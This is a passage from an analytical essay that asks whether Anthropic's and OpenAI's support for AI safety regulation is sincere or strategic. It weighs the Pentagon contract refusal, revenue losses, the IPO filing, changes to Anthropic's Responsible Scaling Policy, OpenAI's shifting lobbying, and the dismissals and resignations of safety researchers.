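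The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year in February. The designation threatened much more revenue. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. A loss of $2 billion would have been about a seventh of a year's revenue at the February rate. Rao had a reason to emphasize the damage, because a company asking for an injunction must show that it faces serious harm. But lying to the court would have been a crime.

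The losses Anthropic could identify in March were smaller. *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* lists a paused deal worth $15 million, a customer that cut $5 million from its contract, and two financial firms that wouldn't sign deals worth $80 million without the right to cancel. Anthropic also lowered its estimate of yearly public-sector revenue from over $500 million to about $350 million. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it called the risk to Anthropic "relatively contained", according to MeriTalk. Total revenue then grew quickly to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, although Lin's orders may have prevented some of the damage Rao feared.

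Critics can point to an offsetting gain in users. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, and it became the top AI app in more than 20 countries (Fortune, 2026). But most new users of a free app pay nothing, and they use computing power that Anthropic was short of. The gain was also far from certain beforehand. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* reported that some of the company's backers worried the refusal would harm its brand. A better commercial explanation for the refusal is that giving in would have hurt the company too, because Anthropic recruits people who care about such limits and some of them might have left.

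Altman publicly supported Anthropic's stand before OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said its agreement protected against the same two uses. If so, OpenAI kept its principles without giving anything up, but it did so by accepting contract language that Anthropic considered too weak to enforce them.

The refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic will risk a large loss for a stated principle. It is weaker evidence about the company's support for regulation, because Anthropic was restricting a government's use of its product, not asking to be regulated itself. A company could sincerely oppose autonomous weapons and still support safety laws only when they helped its business.

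### Chinese customers, donations and the White House

The table compares Anthropic's other costs with its revenue at the time. The figures for Chinese-owned companies assume a loss of $250 million, because Amodei has said only that the loss was several hundred million dollars.

| What Anthropic gave up | Amount | Share of a year's revenue | Gain that critics could point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to Chinese-owned companies | $250 million | 5% of $5 billion | Keeps competitors from learning from Claude, and pleases China hawks |
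| Political donations | $40 million | 0.06% of $65 billion | Grateful legislators and favorable laws |
| Good relations with the White House | Unknown | Unknown | Approval from people who dislike the president |

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, even those operating outside China. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, estimated the lost sales at 5% of revenue, a substantial loss for a young company, though outsiders can't check the figure. But Anthropic also said that such companies could use its models to improve their own by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, so a strategic company might accept the loss to slow down future competitors. The policy also fits Anthropic's support for export controls, so it earns the company some credibility with officials who otherwise distrust it.

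The donations equaled less than six hours of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2026 rate. If a law were worth $1 billion to the company, spending $40 million would pay off as long as it raised the law's chance of passing by more than four percentage points. A strategic company could easily make the same donations, so they show which laws Anthropic wants but not why it wants them.

White House hostility could cost Anthropic more than both. In its registration statement, the company told investors that its advocacy could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls on its models among its unresolved problems with Washington (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

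It is hard to say how much of this hostility came from Anthropic's support for regulation. David Sacks attacked Anthropic over state laws, but Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company" during the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic has also tried to reduce this hostility. Amodei had a private dinner with Trump in September 2026 and attended his meeting of AI executives, according to Lansing. Neither required Anthropic to drop its support for state laws, and the company told investors it expected to continue its political advocacy. A company that supported regulation only for its reputation would have had good reason to become quieter after February.

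### What Anthropic told investors

In its registration statement, which it made public on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that rules it had advocated could slow its growth relative to competitors. It also wrote that its proposals for slowing AI that speeds up AI development could affect when it released new models, and that regulators had used its safety disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more than less open competitors.

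Such a filing is stronger evidence than a blog post because mistakes in it are expensive. Under American securities law, buyers of the shares can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the offering over a false or misleading statement of an important fact. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Investors are also less receptive to talk of sacrifice than customers or recruits are.

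However, the law punishes a company much more for leaving out a risk than for exaggerating one, which encourages boilerplate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300. A company can safely write that regulation "could" slow growth whether the chance is 2% or 60%. Anthropic's statements about what has already happened are more useful as evidence, because it would have gained little by inventing a history of lobbying for rules that burden it and could have been sued for doing so.

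Other parts of the filing make Anthropic look more like an ordinary company. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He reads the filing as saying that its main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and notes its claim that it would lose to competitors otherwise. A month later, Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of that same process. The limit would restrict something Anthropic considers essential to its business, so supporting it gives up more than supporting a transparency law does. But it would also restrict competitors, and Anthropic told investors it would not slow the frontier by itself.

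Critics had already complained about a similar offer in June. Days after confidentially submitting its first draft of the filing, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalls the long-standing accusation of "doom marketing". The company gives up almost nothing by making such an offer, since it doesn't have to slow down until those demanding conditions are met. The offer may still be sincere, but making it isn't strong evidence of sincerity.

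### Anthropic's promise to halt

Anthropic's largest retreat was on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023. The policy sorted models by how dangerous they might be and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would pause training or delay release if a model became too capable for the safeguards the company had ready. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares such policies to Ulysses, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering toward them.

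| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept that promise, but allowed up to six months between tests of a model's progress instead of three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the required protection against theft of models by the company's own insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did |

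Anthropic made the May 2025 change about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it adopted the stricter security level. The timing suggests that the company adjusted a requirement it would soon have to meet. Anthropic said the change clarified which threats that level should cover.

The 2026 version went much further. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It separated the precautions it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. It also added public risk reports every few months and said outsiders would review some of them. These additions make the company easier to check, but they only commit it to explaining the risks, whereas it had previously promised to stop.

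Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping model training while competitors went ahead. He denied that the company was making a U-turn. Anthropic also argued that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that one company couldn't achieve the strongest safeguards alone. In 2023 it had hoped its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar rules.

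This is a reasonable argument against stopping alone, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and began to earn a reputation from it. The company never announced a halt under the policy, so for more than two years it gave up relatively little to keep the promise. It withdrew the promise as its models became more capable and a halt became easier to imagine, which a strategic company would also have done.

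A sincere company might have done the same, because halting had become far more expensive. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published the first version and $380 billion when it published the third, so a halt that destroyed a tenth of its value would have cost $400 million in 2023 and $38 billion in 2026. The retreat shows that the promise was less binding than many people had assumed, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic never cared about it.

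The retreat also exposed a weakness in SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. In its endorsement, Anthropic warned that competition would tempt companies to weaken their safety programs. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and Anthropic weakened its own program less than two months later. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change. Anthropic could fairly cite its own conduct as evidence that voluntary promises need stronger laws behind them.

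### OpenAI's changes since 2023

OpenAI retreated from what it had asked the government to do, rather than from a promise about its own conduct. Altman asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023, but the company opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government exempt companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Two months later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI then opposed SB 53.

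OpenAI's stated reasons were competition with China and the burden of following many state laws. The first had some basis, since DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released a strong and inexpensive model in January 2025, which made any American delay look riskier. Political incentives had also changed. Trump took office that month and promptly revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. The next day he appeared with Altman at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers. Asking the new administration for a licensing agency would have risked OpenAI's relationship with it.

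The change was partly one of tone, since OpenAI had asked for licensing only for much more powerful future models. But its Senate proposal earned it goodwill when no bill was close to creating a licensing agency. By 2025 the states were considering real bills, and OpenAI was opposing requirements much lighter than a license.

OpenAI's position changed again after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, when Altman began to support outside testing and agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. He may have learned from the attack that the danger was closer than he had thought. The attack also made continued resistance riskier for OpenAI, because it made a harsher law more likely. OpenAI asked for strict oversight when doing so carried little risk, opposed it when it might actually be imposed, and supported it again when opposition became risky. That sequence fits a strategic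 company well. Each step could also have been an honest change of mind, but anyone who argues this has to explain why all three steps suited the company's interests.

### Were competition and investors responsible?

Companies often cited competition when they retreated. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Anthropic later argued similarly that one company shouldn't hold back alone.

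Google gave up a limit much like the one Anthropic later lost business for defending against the Pentagon. In 2018, after employees protested a military contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those promises in February 2025, which allowed it to seek that work again. Hassabis and a colleague cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should work with companies to support national security.

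Anthropic is the clearest case of investors making a position harder to keep. In 2024 it refused to let Saudi Arabia buy some of its shares, citing national security. In July 2025 WIRED published an internal message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states. He disliked enriching dictators, but wrote that refusing to let any bad person benefit was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He thought more than $100 billion might be available in the region, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without it. Qatar's state investment fund joined Anthropic's next funding round. Amodei's retreat was partial, since he still opposed building large data centers in the Gulf.

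It is less clear whether investors influenced Anthropic's retreat from its promise to halt. No public document shows that they asked for the change, though few investors would want a company to stop work on its main product. Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two weeks before the change, and it filed to sell shares to the public within months. But two days after announcing the change, it refused the Pentagon, although some of the same backers were nervous. If investors had controlled the company's decisions that week, it would probably have given way to the Pentagon too.

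### Dismissals and resignations

Employees know more than outsiders about whether a company follows its own rules, but companies can discipline them for talking. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information.

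The Associated Press reports that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

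Both accounts could be partly true. A developer needs to keep some information confidential even from friendly evaluators, and researchers can break a sensible rule for good reasons. Without the messages, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have tolerated the same conduct if it had been less embarrassing. But the effect on other staff is the same whatever the company's motive. OpenAI was publicly supporting outside testing, which works only if employees feel free to tell the testers what they know.

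The dismissals followed earlier departures. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI answered that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

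Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. An employee who resigns gives up a salary and any unvested shares, so Coxon's warning is good evidence that the fear inside Anthropic is real. It also counts against the company's claim to be managing the danger well.

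Amodei publicly affirmed Coxon's concerns. Lansing suggests that he had little choice, because the company had already acknowledged in a draft of the share filing that people inside it feared a catastrophe. That may be so, but OpenAI responded differently to its own critics that autumn. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk. Hubinger and Coxon both feared the technology, but they disagreed about whether to keep building it at Anthropic.
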